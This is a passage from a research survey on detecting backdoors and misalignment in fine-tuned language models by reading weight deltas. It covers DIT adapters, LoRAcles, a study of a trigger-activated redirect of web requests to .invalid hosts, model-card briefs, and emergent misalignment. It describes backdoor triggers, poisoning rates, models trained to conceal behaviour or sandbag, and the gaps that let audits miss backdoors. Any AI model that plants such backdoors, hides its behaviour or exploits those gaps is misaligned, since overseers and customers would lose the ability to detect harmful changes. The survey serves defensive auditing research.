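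1. Choose a label, such as "Harry Potter", and have a language model answer questions in the role of a Harry Potter fan.
2. Fine-tune the base model on those answers, and repeat for thousands of other labels.
3. Train one further LoRA adapter, the DIT adapter, on all these fine-tunes together. Each step attaches it to one of them, asks "What topic have you been trained on?", and adjusts only the DIT adapter, so that the correct label becomes a more likely answer.
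4. Attach the finished DIT adapter to a new fine-tune and ask the same question.

Attaching an adapter adds its product D to the weights, which gives W + ΔW + D. The order of addition doesn't matter, so W + D can be seen as an interpreter that takes ΔW as its input. Text still passes through weights that contain the delta, so DIT is a mixed check, and anything the fine-tune has learned about hiding its behaviour can affect the answer.

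The main test used 4,760 rank-1 adapters, each with its own hidden topic. One fine-tuned model, for example, brought up the NBA only if the prompt began with "Your SEP code is" and three particular digits. The DIT adapter was trained on 4,660 of the deltas and tested on the other 100. A language model graded the answers on a five-point scale, where 5 is best.

On Qwen3-4B, DIT averaged 4.76. Asking the same question without the DIT adapter scored 1.21, and having another model guess the topic from replies to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The guessing method did about as well as DIT when each of the 20 questions began with the trigger, but an auditor wouldn't know the trigger.

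The DIT adapter coped well with new triggers but not with a new kind of training:

| Fine-tunes in the test | DIT's average grade, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|
| Hidden topic, same kind of trigger as in training | 4.76 |
| Hidden topic, trigger is an invisible character at the start of the prompt | 4.66 |
| Hidden topic, trigger is an invisible character at a random place | 4.58 |
| No hidden topic, trained on news stories that share a headline | 1.25 |

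DIT also worked on LoRA adapters of higher rank and on full fine-tunes of Gemma 3 4B. It did worse on full fine-tunes of Qwen3-4B, but still better than the simple baselines. A second DIT adapter, trained on 8,760 news deltas, averaged a grade of 4.22 on recovering headlines but scored only 1.22 on hidden topics. The team attributes this to the small and uniform training sets.

DIT also failed to name triggers. The team retrained it to report the three digits instead of the topic, and it got none of the 100 test cases right on any of five base models. One possible reason, which the team describes as partly speculative, is that a network can recognise a trigger without storing it in readable form. The team compares this to a program that scrambles its input and outputs "yes" if the result matches a stored value. Reading the program shows that it can output "yes", but not which input produces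 that output.

### More varied examples

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the DIT recipe to Llama 3.3 70B with a much wider range of fine-tunes, including backdoors, harmful role-play and models that hide their abilities. They added a second training stage that favours accurate descriptions over invented ones. An AI agent using the resulting adapter identified the hidden behaviour in 59% of its AuditBench investigations, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. An investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten guesses was right.

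The adapter could also describe some kinds of fine-tune it was not trained on. Nine models had learned to answer harmful requests written in a cipher while behaving normally in plain English. When a program condensed the adapter's answers into five guesses, the right one was among them in 57.8% of runs. The answers described the harmful compliance but never mentioned the cipher.

Several hundred fine-tunes are still few enough for an adapter to memorise. In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) trained an adapter on 520 of Shenoy and colleagues' fine-tunes of Qwen3-14B. It had nearly memorised them after 300 steps, and its AuditBench results then declined slightly. The team used almost no extra compute to create more examples by averaging the weights of two fine-tunes and merging their descriptions, a method that recombines known behaviours but can't add new ones. This raised the share of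 correct answers by 4.7 percentage points, a relative gain of 31%. The gain was only 0.36 points on the models that had learned from documents and then been penalised for confessing.

### Giving the delta to a separate model

*LoRAcles* (2026) addresses the shortage of examples by training each adapter on a small set of ordinary documents, of the kind used to train base models, instead of on a designed behaviour. The answers to questions about the adapter come from those documents. For example, one set might be a page of advice on managing asthma, and the matching answer would be a summary of that advice. This is called self-supervised training because nobody has to invent or label a behaviour. The team trained up to 100,000 adapters in this way, and performance improved smoothly as the number grew, although the team thinks the method may need refinement to scale further.

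A LoRAcle is a copy of the base model with its own trained adapter. The model card *LoRAcle*, for a version that reads fine-tunes of Qwen3-Coder-30B, gives the procedure:

1. Take the 16 strongest singular directions of the delta for each of seven matrix types in each of 48 layers. For writers, keep the output directions. For readers, keep the input directions. Every vector then has 2,048 numbers, the width of the residual stream.
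2. Put 5,376 placeholder tokens in the prompt, one for each vector, followed by the auditor's question.
3. Run the LoRAcle. After an early layer, add each vector to the internal state at its placeholder, scaled to the length of that state.
4. Let the LoRAcle write its answer.

The toy delta with rows (3, 3) and (1, −1) would give the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) if it belonged to a writer, and (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) if it belonged to a reader. The other half of each piece is lost, so for a writer the LoRAcle receives what the piece adds to the stream but not the hidden pattern that triggers it. The scaling in step 3 also removes the pieces' strengths but keeps their order.

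This check is weight-only. The tuned model never runs, so it can't output denials of its behaviour even if it was trained to.

The LoRAcles team reports that its method can describe some behaviours from the weights of full fine-tunes. The Qwen3-Coder procedure for full fine-tunes first reduces each matrix's delta to its 16 strongest pieces, which may discard most of its energy. LoRAcles can also detect subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data with no visible connection to it, such as number lists written by another model with that trait. The team describes LoRAcles as the first tool with non-trivial success at naming semantic triggers, which depend on what a prompt is about. These triggers are an easier target than DIT's three random digits because a topic or task is more likely to correspond to directions the base model already uses.

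### Which AuditBench score should an auditor use?

The project's model cards on Hugging Face give two scores for each LoRAcle. The April 2026 checkpoint comes from *blessed_run_2* (ceselder, 2026), and the Llama version comes from *llamacle_drgrpo_v1_step20*. A third version accepts adapters of different ranks (ceselder, *Dynamic-rank LoRAcle (v2, rslora)*).

| LoRAcle | Base model | AuditBench models with at least one correct reply | Correct replies, average |
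|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 checkpoint | Qwen3-14B | 78.6% | 56.0% |
| Llama version | Llama 3.3 70B | 74.1% | 51.7% |
| Variable-rank version | Qwen3-14B | 48.2% | 13.1% |

The April checkpoint gave two replies to each of three prompts for each of 56 models. At least one of the six replies was correct for 44 models (78.6%). Of all 336 replies, 56.0% were correct.

The higher score assumes that someone can pick out the correct reply, but an auditor who gets six different replies doesn't know which one is right. The average is the better measure for an auditor who plans to act on a single reply. The higher score is relevant if the auditor will test all six replies on the tuned model, but that audit no longer relies on the weights alone.

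The two scores together also show how consistent the replies are. Among models with at least one correct reply, the April checkpoint was right in about 71% of replies and the variable-rank version in about 27%. Agreement between replies could therefore suggest that an answer is correct, but only if wrong replies tend to disagree with one another, which the scores don't measure.

Even 56% is probably optimistic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded both the test replies and the replies during the last stage of training, so the LoRAcle may have learned to satisfy that particular grader. The checkpoint was also chosen for its results on these same tests. After five more training cycles, the LoRAcle's success at naming triggers in 20 held-out backdoors fell from 60% to 35%, if any correct reply counts as a success. It averaged 27.4% on 22 other models unlike its training data.

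Loose paraphrases of the hidden behaviours in the answer key also inflated scores, by a factor of about 1.3 to 2.5 in tests of the variable-rank version. A match with the key doesn't establish that the model behaves as described. Some of the Qwen3-14B models failed Kane and colleagues' check of their documented behaviour, and a LoRAcle may get credit for recognising the topic of such a model's training data.

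Training on more adapters seems to help. Two runs differed only in the number of training adapters, with 2,500 in *loracle-ablation-N2500-loras* and 5,000 in *loracle-ablation-N5000-loras*. The share of AuditBench models with at least one correct reply rose from 14.3% in the smaller run to 25.0% in the larger. But the number of triggers named for 20 held-out backdoors fell from eight to three, so results on sets this small need caution.

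### Does it read the weights or guess?

A model that ignored the delta could still produce plausible descriptions, and some would be right by luck. To test for this, the LoRAcle project keeps a fine-tune's question and correct answer but replaces its vectors with those of another fine-tune. It then measures the loss, which is the average negative log probability that the LoRAcle gives each token of the correct answer. A model that ignored the vectors would have the same loss after the swap.

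The *LoRAcle* for Qwen3-Coder-30B had these losses on 181 held-out fine-tunes:

| Vectors in the prompt | Loss | Typical probability of each correct token |
|---|---|---|
| From the fine-tune in question | 1.80 | 17% |
| Random numbers | 2.49 | 8% |
| From another fine-tune | 2.68 | 7% |

The typical probability is roughly twice as high with the correct vectors as with random ones, so the LoRAcle does use them. Vectors from another fine-tune do more harm than random ones because they lead the LoRAcle towards the wrong description.

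This test can expose a failure that fluent answers would hide. In the first variable-rank version, swapping the vectors made no difference, and the model scored 0% on AuditBench. The second version changed how the scale of the training adapters depended on their rank. Its loss differed by 0.49 between correct and swapped vectors, and the model reached the scores in the earlier table.

However, a model could pass by recognising only an adapter's general topic. In *From LoRA to Language* (November 2026), Dintakurthy Swadha, Shekar and colleagues set a harder task. They turned skill documents, which instruct a model in how to handle a type of task, into adapters and tried to recover the instructions. One program used the weights to pick the right document out of 237 candidates for all 37 test adapters. But when a language model had to write the document from a learned summary of the weights,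 it recovered only 22.7% of the key instructions. That would have looked like partial success without the comparison to a wrong adapter, which yielded 22.5%.

Running the adapted model worked better. The team attached a small trained adapter to it, much as in DIT, and recovered 39% to 44% of the instructions, compared with at most 1.5% when they swapped in the wrong adapter. They didn't test a LoRAcle on this task, so another weight-only method might recover more than theirs did.

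Most of these successes came from adapters that had stored the document's text during training. When adapters had learned only to behave as the document instructed, the same method recovered 1% to 2%, even though the adapters had learned much of the skill. This matters for audits because a harmful fine-tune is usually trained on examples of behaviour, without a written description of it. LoRAcle also did better on models trained on documents. On Llama, at least one of its replies was correct for about 86% of the AuditBench models trained on documents, compared with 47% or 79% of those trained on conversations, depending on the secrecy training.

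### Invented details and missed behaviours

*LoRAcles* warns that its models are prone to hallucination, which means stating things that are false or unsupported by the input. The Qwen3-Coder version usually gets the subject and style of the training data right but can attach a fact to the wrong name. This is a minor error in a summary of celebrity news but a serious one in an audit, where the wrong name could be the host that receives stolen data or the customer whose requests trigger the backdoor.

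Self-describing fine-tunes have a related problem. Shenoy and colleagues' adapter tends to report some behaviours from the training set even when a model lacks them, especially when they attach it to the unmodified base model. They measured this for sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. Replies claimed some form of sandbagging 33.0% of the time for two models that did it and 15.8% of the time for AuditBench models trained to do other things. A single such reply therefore only about doubles the odds that a model is sandbagging.

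The mix of training examples also affects how often an adapter reports harm. When Shenoy and colleagues added models with harmless roles to the training set, the average rate at which their adapter named misaligned AuditBench behaviours fell from 40.5% to 25.6%. They suspect that the many harmless examples biased it toward harmless answers.

An auditor would need to know how often a LoRAcle describes harmful behaviour in ordinary fine-tunes. AuditBench can't show this because it has no clean models. *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) reports a similar measurement for toy networks of about 2,000 weights. A language model trained to answer questions about the networks' raw weights caught 94% of one type of backdoor but also flagged 20% of clean networks.

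LoRAcles also tend to miss changes; according to the team, they currently report only the most salient ones, which limits their use on broad fine-tunes. Using more directions helps up to a point. With the variable-rank version, which was trained on at most 32 directions per matrix, the share of AuditBench models with at least one correct reply rose from 8.9% with one direction per matrix to 42.9% with 48, then fell to 32.1% with 64.

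Self-description has the same weakness. Shenoy and colleagues attached their adapter to a model that exploits 52 biases of reward models, then asked the model 100 general questions about itself. It described 16 of the biases but never the overall aim of scoring well with reward models. The adapter had learned to report one behaviour per model.

### A new reader for every base model

A LoRAcle's input vectors have meaning only inside the base model they came from, so every base model needs its own LoRAcle. DIT adapters have the same restriction. Both require a large collection of fine-tunes to build. The Qwen3-Coder LoRAcle was trained on about 13,400 adapters, in one pass on a single high-end GPU. Each of those adapters had been trained for 16 steps. Shenoy and colleagues needed fewer fine-tunes, but they had to design the behaviours, train versions of a 70-billion-weight model, and train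 the describing adapter in two stages.

A hub can spread this cost over thousands of uploads, but a customer checking one delivery would probably need someone else to supply the reader. For each reading, a model as large as the base must also process more than 5,000 tokens, roughly ten pages of text, before it starts to answer. Bulut's twelve-pass comparison may well take less computation, so speed is not a good reason to choose a LoRAcle over running the tuned model.

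## Can a reviewer separate an unwanted change from a requested one?

An auditor with a perfect description of a delta would still need a statement of what the fine-tune was meant to do before deciding whether the change is a problem. Suppose a fine-tuned coding model sends web requests to hosts that end in .invalid when the task names hosts that end in .test. For one customer, this could be data theft. Another customer may have moved its servers and paid a supplier to make this change. Both could receive identical weights, so a check that takes only the delta as input must give both the same verdict, which will be wrong for one of them.

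Even a secret trigger can be a requested change. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor4Good*, trained models with triggers for useful purposes, such as switching on stricter refusals, unlocking restricted medical answers or making a model identify itself. They argue that whether such a mechanism is a threat or a safety feature depends on intent and governance. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, similarly concluded that without assumptions about the structure of the training data, nobody can distinguish a planted backdoor from a feature that occurs there naturally.

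In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave a language model the training data and access to both the base model and the fine-tune, but did not tell it what the customer wanted. This auditor detected 56.2% of harmful fine-tunes at a false positive rate of 1%. Some of its high risk scores for harmless fine-tunes were arguably justified. One of the harmless training sets taught a model to write insecure code for educational purposes, and they acknowledge that an adversary could use such a model to obtain exploits. Whether this behavior is a fault depends on who ordered the model and who will have access to it.

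In Bulut's task, the reviewer should flag a fine-tune only if it makes a change that is relevant to security and goes beyond the customer's written brief. This suits a customer checking a delivery, but a hub would also have to worry about harmful changes that somebody requested, such as training a model to write phishing emails.

### Turning a delta into one page

Bulut's November 2026 study starts with Gemma 3 270M, a small open-weight model from Google. He first tuned it for coding on clean data, then made 1,424 full fine-tunes and 96 LoRA adapters from the result. He trained each on 600 web-request tasks and between 300 and 4,800 general coding examples. In those with the main backdoor, a third of the web-request tasks mentioned a project name, such as "the Beech trial", and the answers to these tasks replaced .test with .invalid. These poisoned examples made up 22%, 11% or 4% of the total,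 depending on the amount of general data.

A fixed script summarises each delta in two tables of 40 rows. For the first, the directions table, it applies the logit lens to strong output directions from every layer and lists the tokens that align best with them, favouring tokens that are rare in ordinary answers and don't appear for clean fine-tunes. This table misses a lot. The strongest singular directions showed "test" and "invalid" together in only 10 of the 17 backdoored fine-tunes that Bulut used to develop the method.

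The second table, the answer-token table, uses the whole change in one component, the feed-forward part of the last layer. No other layer follows it, so the script can score its output directly against the vocabulary:

1. Collect the 115 distinct tokens in the reference answers to six ordinary web-request tasks.
2. Feed the input vector for one of these tokens to the last feed-forward part, once with the base weights and once with the tuned weights.
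3. Subtract the base output from the tuned output, and score the difference against all 262,144 tokens in the vocabulary.
4. Express each score as a number of standard deviations above or below the average, and list the five highest.

The input vector only approximates the model's internal state when it is about to write that token, because the real state also depends on the rest of the text.

On the page for one backdoored fine-tune, row 41 has the answer token "test". The five tokens that the fine-tuning raised most are all forms of "invalid", and the top one scores 9.0. Every host name in the six tasks ends in "test", so a reader can infer that the fine-tune pushes the model towards "invalid" when it is about to write "test".

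Most rows are noise, because all fine-tuning raises some tokens. Row 42 of the same page, for example, lists code symbols such as "<=" for the answer token ",". To help the reader recognise noise, Bulut trained 22 clean fine-tunes, and each row gives the number of them that raise the same token. For "invalid" at "test" the number is zero. The row also shows how many standard deviations the token's score lies above the average for the clean fine-tunes. Row 41's value of 9.9 is not unusual, because when the script compared each clean fine-tune with the others, the top row had a value between 5.8 and 14.2. The size of the change therefore doesn't reveal this backdoor, and a reader has to notice which word is rising and where.

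### Comparing the page with the brief

GPT-6 Astra received the page, the six tasks and the brief. It returned up to three findings and a probability, from 0 to 100, that the fine-tune did something security-relevant that the brief didn't cover. A score above 50 counted as a flag. Under the standard brief, the fine-tune was supposed to improve web-request code without changing where requests go. Bulut fixed the prompt, the threshold and the success criteria before he built the test set.

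| Full fine-tunes | Brief and page | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | Standard brief | 40 of 47 |
| Clean | Standard brief | 7 of 320 |
| Backdoored | Rows that show the redirect removed | 0 of 47 |
| Backdoored | Same number of other rows removed | 41 of 47 |
| Backdoored | Brief allows the redirect to .invalid | 1 of 47 |
| Backdoored | Brief allows a redirect to a different domain | 42 of 47 |
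| Clean | Brief allows a redirect to .invalid | 6 of 320 |

In all 40 flagged cases under the standard brief, Astra's first finding correctly described the replacement. The 95% upper bound on the false positive rate is 4.07%. When Bulut removed the rows that revealed the replacement, Astra flagged nothing, so its verdicts depended on those rows.

The results for different briefs are the most direct evidence on intent. A check that ignored the brief would give a backdoored fine-tune the same verdict under the standard brief and the two that allow a redirect, so it would be wrong at least once. Astra gave all three correct verdicts for 39 of the 47 backdoored fine-tunes. For the fine-tune with row 41, it reported the same replacement under the standard brief and the one that allowed it, but its score was 93 under the first and 5 under the second.

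An earlier pilot by Bulut suggests how much this context may matter. He gave a frontier model the weights and let it write its own analysis code. Given pairs of one backdoored and one clean fine-tune, it picked the backdoored one in 17 of 17 pairs, but it flagged only 2 of 17 backdoored models when it judged them one at a time. In many of the cases it missed, it had noticed that the output was different, but it was unwilling to report a backdoor when it couldn't identify a trigger. The later study added both the brief and the page, so the brief's share of the improvement is unknown.

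Detection was weaker when the backdoor made up less of the training data. Astra missed one of 16 fine-tunes when 22% of the examples were poisoned, one of 15 at 11%, and five of 16 at 4%. Six of the seven pages it got wrong listed "invalid", but most had only one or two rows that showed the redirect. Bulut did not test lower rates.

He also made 640 clean fine-tunes from tasks that openly asked for .invalid hosts, and Astra flagged five of them. Across 736 fine-tunes of this type, including 96 from another part of the study, only two pages listed the word "invalid". The base model could already write such hosts when asked, so these fine-tunes probably had little to learn. The result shows that the page leaves out most words that merely appeared in a fine-tune's training data, but not that Astra could recognise such a word as harmless if the page did list it.

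The page shows the new host but not the trigger, so a reviewer who sees only this page can check whether the customer asked for the redirect, but not whether it happens under the conditions the customer had in mind. A customer who orders a move to a new domain wants every request to go there, whereas these backdoored models redirect requests only after a secret phrase. The study counts passing them as correct when the brief allows the redirect.

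### Changes that the page was not designed to show

Bulut designed the page around the .invalid redirect, and Astra did worse on most other hidden rules. All the fine-tunes in the next table had the standard brief.

| Hidden rule | Harmful? | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect to .localhost | Yes | 14 of 16 |
| Redirect to a look-alike domain | Yes | 11 of 16 |
| Extra request to a host that collects usage data | Yes | 6 of 15 |
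| One character of the host name changed | Yes | 0 of 12 |
| Two rules proposed by another language model | Yes | 2 of 16 |
| Renamed variable or added header | No | 0 of 16 |
| Two rules proposed by another language model | No | 1 of 13 |

Astra correctly described the extra request in only one of the 15 cases. One of the harmful rules proposed by the other model, Gemini 4, replaced a check for failed requests with one that checks nothing. Astra flagged none of the eight fine-tunes with that rule. Bulut considers the groups with proposed rules too small to support a conclusion, because many of the fine-tunes failed to learn their rule. He interprets the whole pattern to mean that the method finds rules that replace an entire token at a place the page covers.

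The zero for renamed variables and added headers is weak evidence of good judgement, because Astra mostly didn't report these rules. Its first finding concerned the harmless rule in only four of the 16 reviews, and in one of those it gave the wrong new name for the variable. In most of the other reviews, it may have passed the fine-tune because it didn't notice the rule. To show that a reviewer can recognise a hidden rule and judge it harmless, a test would need pages on which the rule is as visible as the redirect.

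A small experiment on Gemma 3 1B, which has about four times as many weights, was more encouraging. Astra flagged all nine backdoored fine-tunes and none of the 27 clean ones, and the row for "test" came first in the answer-token table on every backdoored page. When the brief allowed the redirect, Astra still flagged two of the nine. It classed the redirect as permitted but reported a second replacement that the brief didn't allow.

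The choice of reader also matters. Gemini 4 flagged 42 of the 47 fine-tunes with the main backdoor and one of 80 clean ones. Astra did about the same, flagging 40 of the backdoored fine-tunes and none of the clean ones. An open-weight Qwen 3.8 model with 27 billion weights, which Bulut ran on his own computer, flagged no fine-tunes in either set. It was the only smaller reader he tried, so the study doesn't establish how capable a reader has to be.

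### What the language model and the weights add

A short script did about as well as Astra on the same pages. It selects rows where the answer token belongs to a host name or path and the most strongly raised token doesn't occur in the example answers. It scores each of these rows by multiplying its distance from the clean fine-tunes by one plus the number of other raised tokens that are forms of the same word. Row 41 has a distance of 9.9 and four other forms of "invalid", so its score is 9.9 × 5 = 49.5.

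The script and Astra each flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored fine-tunes, but the script also flagged 26 of the 320 clean ones, while Astra flagged seven. Bulut's main comparison covered seven groups of reviews, with clean and backdoored fine-tunes under different briefs. It used balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on cases that should and should not be flagged. Astra scored 92.8% and the script 88.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

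Astra's advantages are mainly practical. It can read a brief in plain English, while the script needs a machine-readable list of permitted changes. Astra also worked on the 1B model with the same prompt, but the script, with its old threshold, flagged 17 of the 27 clean fine-tunes there. An even simpler script, which uses only the top row's distance from the clean fine-tunes and skips rows the brief permits, gave the right answer in all 81 reviews in the 1B experiment, whereas Astra got three wrong. However, this simpler script had found no backdoors on the smaller model.

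Bulut also could not show any advantage from using the weights. His twelve-pass output comparison produces a page listing tokens that could replace an answer token. A replacement is listed if the fine-tune makes it at least twice as likely in at least three of the six tasks. None of the tasks contains the trigger, but "invalid" in place of "test" was the top row on 45 of the 47 pages for backdoored fine-tunes. The backdoor evidently has a small effect on ordinary text, even though the models almost never redirect a request there. Astra used these pages to flag 46 of the 47 backdoored fine-tunes and one of 160 clean ones. Seven backdoored fine-tunes were caught only from the outputs and one only from the weights (p = 0.07).

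### Why the page failed on adapters

The gap was much wider for LoRA adapters. Astra flagged none of the 48 backdoored or 48 clean adapters from the weight page. From the output comparison, it flagged 41 backdoored adapters and one clean one. The adapters had therefore learned the backdoor, but the weight page didn't show it.

The design of the page is part of the reason. Bulut's adapters changed only attention matrices, so the last feed-forward part stayed the same and the answer-token table, which had the clearest evidence in full fine-tunes, was empty. The directions table covers only what each layer writes, so it can't show changes to the query and key matrices, which control which tokens the model attends to. Half of the adapters changed only the query and value matrices, and "invalid" appeared on none of their pages. It appeared on seven pages for the other half, which changed all four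 attention matrices, but Astra flagged none of those either.

Other evidence suggests that adapters of this sort can be readable. The 20-number detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues separated clean from poisoned adapters using attention matrices alone, although it may have detected differences in training recipe rather than the poisoning. The team also applied a vocabulary readout to the strongest direction of one attention matrix and looked for forms of "HACK", the start of the backdoor's fixed reply. These forms ranked near the top mainly at the higher poisoning rates. A crude, fixed reply is probably easier to read than a changed host name. Many adapters, including Lelle's, also change feed-forward matrices, which would give the answer-token table something to show. Bulut did not test any such adapters.

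### Who writes the brief?

Bulut assumes that the brief is correct, and his prompt tells the reviewer to trust it. This is reasonable if the customer wrote the brief when it ordered the work. Regulators of medical devices already use a similar arrangement. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2024) recommended that when makers apply to market a device containing AI, they describe the modifications they plan and how they will develop and validate them. The current version of this guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The maker still writes the plan, but it does so before making the change, and the regulator can object.

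In other settings, the only statement of purpose may come from the party under audit. The EU's AI Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation (European Commission, *Article 3*). On a public hub, the closest thing to a brief is the model card, a description the uploader writes. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that 67% of the models on Hugging Face had a card, with a median length of about 238 words. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) checked cards by hand and found that they lacked information about training data for nearly 68% of models, a description of direct use for 85%, and a statement of out-of-scope uses for 99%.

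Popular models have better documentation, but it is still uneven. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, found cards for 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models, but the cards seldom disclosed how other models had shaped the training, for example by generating the data. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards.

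If a card says only "improved for coding", a reviewer can't tell from it whether a new host is allowed. The reviewer could flag every change the card doesn't mention, which would produce many false alarms, or judge changes by a general idea of harm, which would miss those that are harmful only to a particular customer. Bulut's results don't show how well a reviewer would do with such a card, because his standard brief explicitly ruled out changes to hosts, paths and the number of requests. That wording also pointed Astra towards the kind of change he had planted.

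Even a detailed brief won't list the side effects of honest training. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) compared models before and after real interventions and found both intended and unexpected behavioural changes. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) focuses on unintended changes relevant to alignment. If a change is missing from the brief, the customer has reason to ask the supplier about it, but not yet to allege an attack. The customer may still want to reject the fine-tune, because an accidental change can do as much damage as a deliberate one.

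A supplier can also write an inaccurate brief by accident. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) studies a similar problem in software, where AI agents write descriptions that don't match the code changes they submit. A dishonest supplier could list the attack in the brief as a planned feature. When Bulut changed the brief to allow the redirect, the number of backdoored fine-tunes that Astra flagged fell from 40 to one. He was testing whether the reviewer follows the brief, but the result also indicates how much protection a customer would lose by accepting a false one.

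The lie would be in writing, so a customer who knows its own systems might question an unfamiliar host. The customer can make such a lie harder by being the one to write the brief, before training starts, and listing the hosts that the model's code may contact. The supplier would then have to ask for any exception.

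## Can a delta reveal misalignment that has no trigger?

In Bulut's tests, a reviewer could catch a backdoor by noticing the word "invalid" in the wrong place. Broad misalignment usually has no such marker. A misaligned model may praise a dictator in one answer and recommend a crime in the next, although its training data mentioned neither. An auditor therefore has to look for a change in the model's general disposition, which may have come from data that looked harmless.

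Emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in models trained on insecure code, is the best-studied example of misalignment without a trigger. Domingues and colleagues list other kinds of training that cause it, including incorrect advice, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores answers) and even expressions of aesthetic preference. Innocent-looking data can also teach an unwanted trait through subliminal learning, which LoRAcles can detect. The framing of the examples can matter too. When Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared.

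The effect is also uneven. Betley and colleagues measured the 20% rate on eight selected questions, and the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes broad misalignment that varies between questions. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours, such as deception, sycophancy and hostility to humans. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviours had increased, so a single misalignment score may combine quite different changes.

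Some evidence suggests a common cause. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct identical answers after prompts that described the speaker as either reckless or cautious. The differences between the model's internal states gave a small set of "persona" directions, which were similar across four unrelated subjects. Removing these directions from the internal state throughout a harmful fine-tuning run cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding them to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. The removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data, so its effect may not be specific to broad misalignment. If many harmful fine-tunes strengthen the same persona, their deltas might also have something in common.

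### A direction for a trait

Constanza Fierro and Fabien Roger (2025) proposed a way to look for it. They have a model answer simple questions under an instruction to show a trait, such as "evil", and again under an instruction to show the opposite. They fine-tune one copy of the base model on each set of answers, without the instructions, and subtract the two deltas:

w = ΔW₊ − ΔW₋

The result is a direction in weight space. To score a new fine-tune, they measure the cosine similarity between its delta and w:

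cos(ΔW, w) = ⟨ΔW, w⟩ / (‖ΔW‖ ‖w‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching entries across all the matrices. Dividing by the bottom removes the effect of the sizes of the two changes. In a toy example, the fine-tune that teaches the trait has a delta with rows (2, 1) and (0, 2), and the fine-tune that teaches the opposite has a delta with rows (−2, 1) and (0, 2). Subtracting the second delta from the first gives w, with rows (4, 0) and (0, 0).

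| New fine-tune | Rows of its delta | Cosine with ΔW₊ | Cosine with w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the trait, among other changes | (3, 0) and (0, 4) | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Shares only the format of the training answers | (0, 1) and (0, 2) | 0.75 | 0 |

Without the subtraction, the second fine-tune would look suspicious merely because it had learned to answer in the same format.

Fierro and Roger scored models fine-tuned on datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, and models fine-tuned on control datasets, against two "evil" directions. They built one direction from personality questions and the other from the deltas of emergent-misalignment fine-tunes. With a few exceptions, the scores showed which models had learned from the harmful datasets. This check uses only the weights, whereas the method in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) finds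 directions for seven traits in the base model's internal states and has to run each new checkpoint to measure them.

Adding a sycophancy direction to a model's weights also changed the content of its answers, and this worked better than adding a vector to its internal state on questions unlike the training data. Even so, Fierro and Roger doubt that a single, possibly unreliable number is enough to act on. They also expect the method to miss misalignment that arises from a model's reasoning at run time, if training has not strengthened a misaligned persona.

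### Adapters that push in one direction

It isn't obvious why training on insecure code should move the weights in the same direction as training on "evil" answers to personality questions. One possible reason is that some adapters do little more than push the model's internal state in a fixed direction, whatever the text. Researchers can produce the same kind of push by adding a vector, called a steering vector, to the internal state.

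In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on Gemma 3 12B. They trained rank-64 adapters on a single layer, including one that taught the model to choose safe options over risky ones. They then recorded the vectors the adapters added to the layer's output for 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all pairs had a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1. A rank-1 adapter would always produce this result, but a rank-64 adapter could have added vectors in many different directions.

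The logit lens gave readable tokens for the common direction in the safety adapter. The top ten included "cautious", "cautions" and words for "reduction" in several languages. This is promising for detecting behaviour that has no trigger, because a direction that acts on all text doesn't depend on a secret input.

The mechanism has limits. Wang and colleagues also trained adapters to learn numerical functions and the identities of disguised cities, and the directions for these tasks had no readable tokens. When they trained steering vectors directly for one function, different random seeds gave vectors with low similarity. A fixed vector can even create a backdoor. They added one at the end of every prompt, and the model chose risky options when the trigger was present and safe ones when it wasn't. A single vector also isn't always enough to learn a task. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only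 Adaptation* (2025) found that steering vectors matched other training methods on most mathematical reasoning tests, but where they fell short, LoRA usually closed the gap.

Even two adapters that push in exactly the same direction can have dissimilar deltas. If each delta has one piece, with output directions u₁ and u₂ and input directions v₁ and v₂, then

cos(ΔW₁, ΔW₂) = (u₁·u₂)(v₁·v₂)

If the output directions are identical but the input directions have a similarity of only 0.1, the deltas also have a similarity of 0.1. This could easily happen with LoRA, where the input directions come from a matrix A that starts out random. If A changes little during training, adapters with different seeds will keep different input directions even if they learn the same trait.

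### Does misalignment show in the weight change?

One solution is to compare only the output side. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, first found a direction p that separates a model's internal states on misaligned answers from those on aligned ones. They then measured how much of each writer's delta points along p:

enrichment = d ‖pᵀΔW‖² / ‖ΔW‖²

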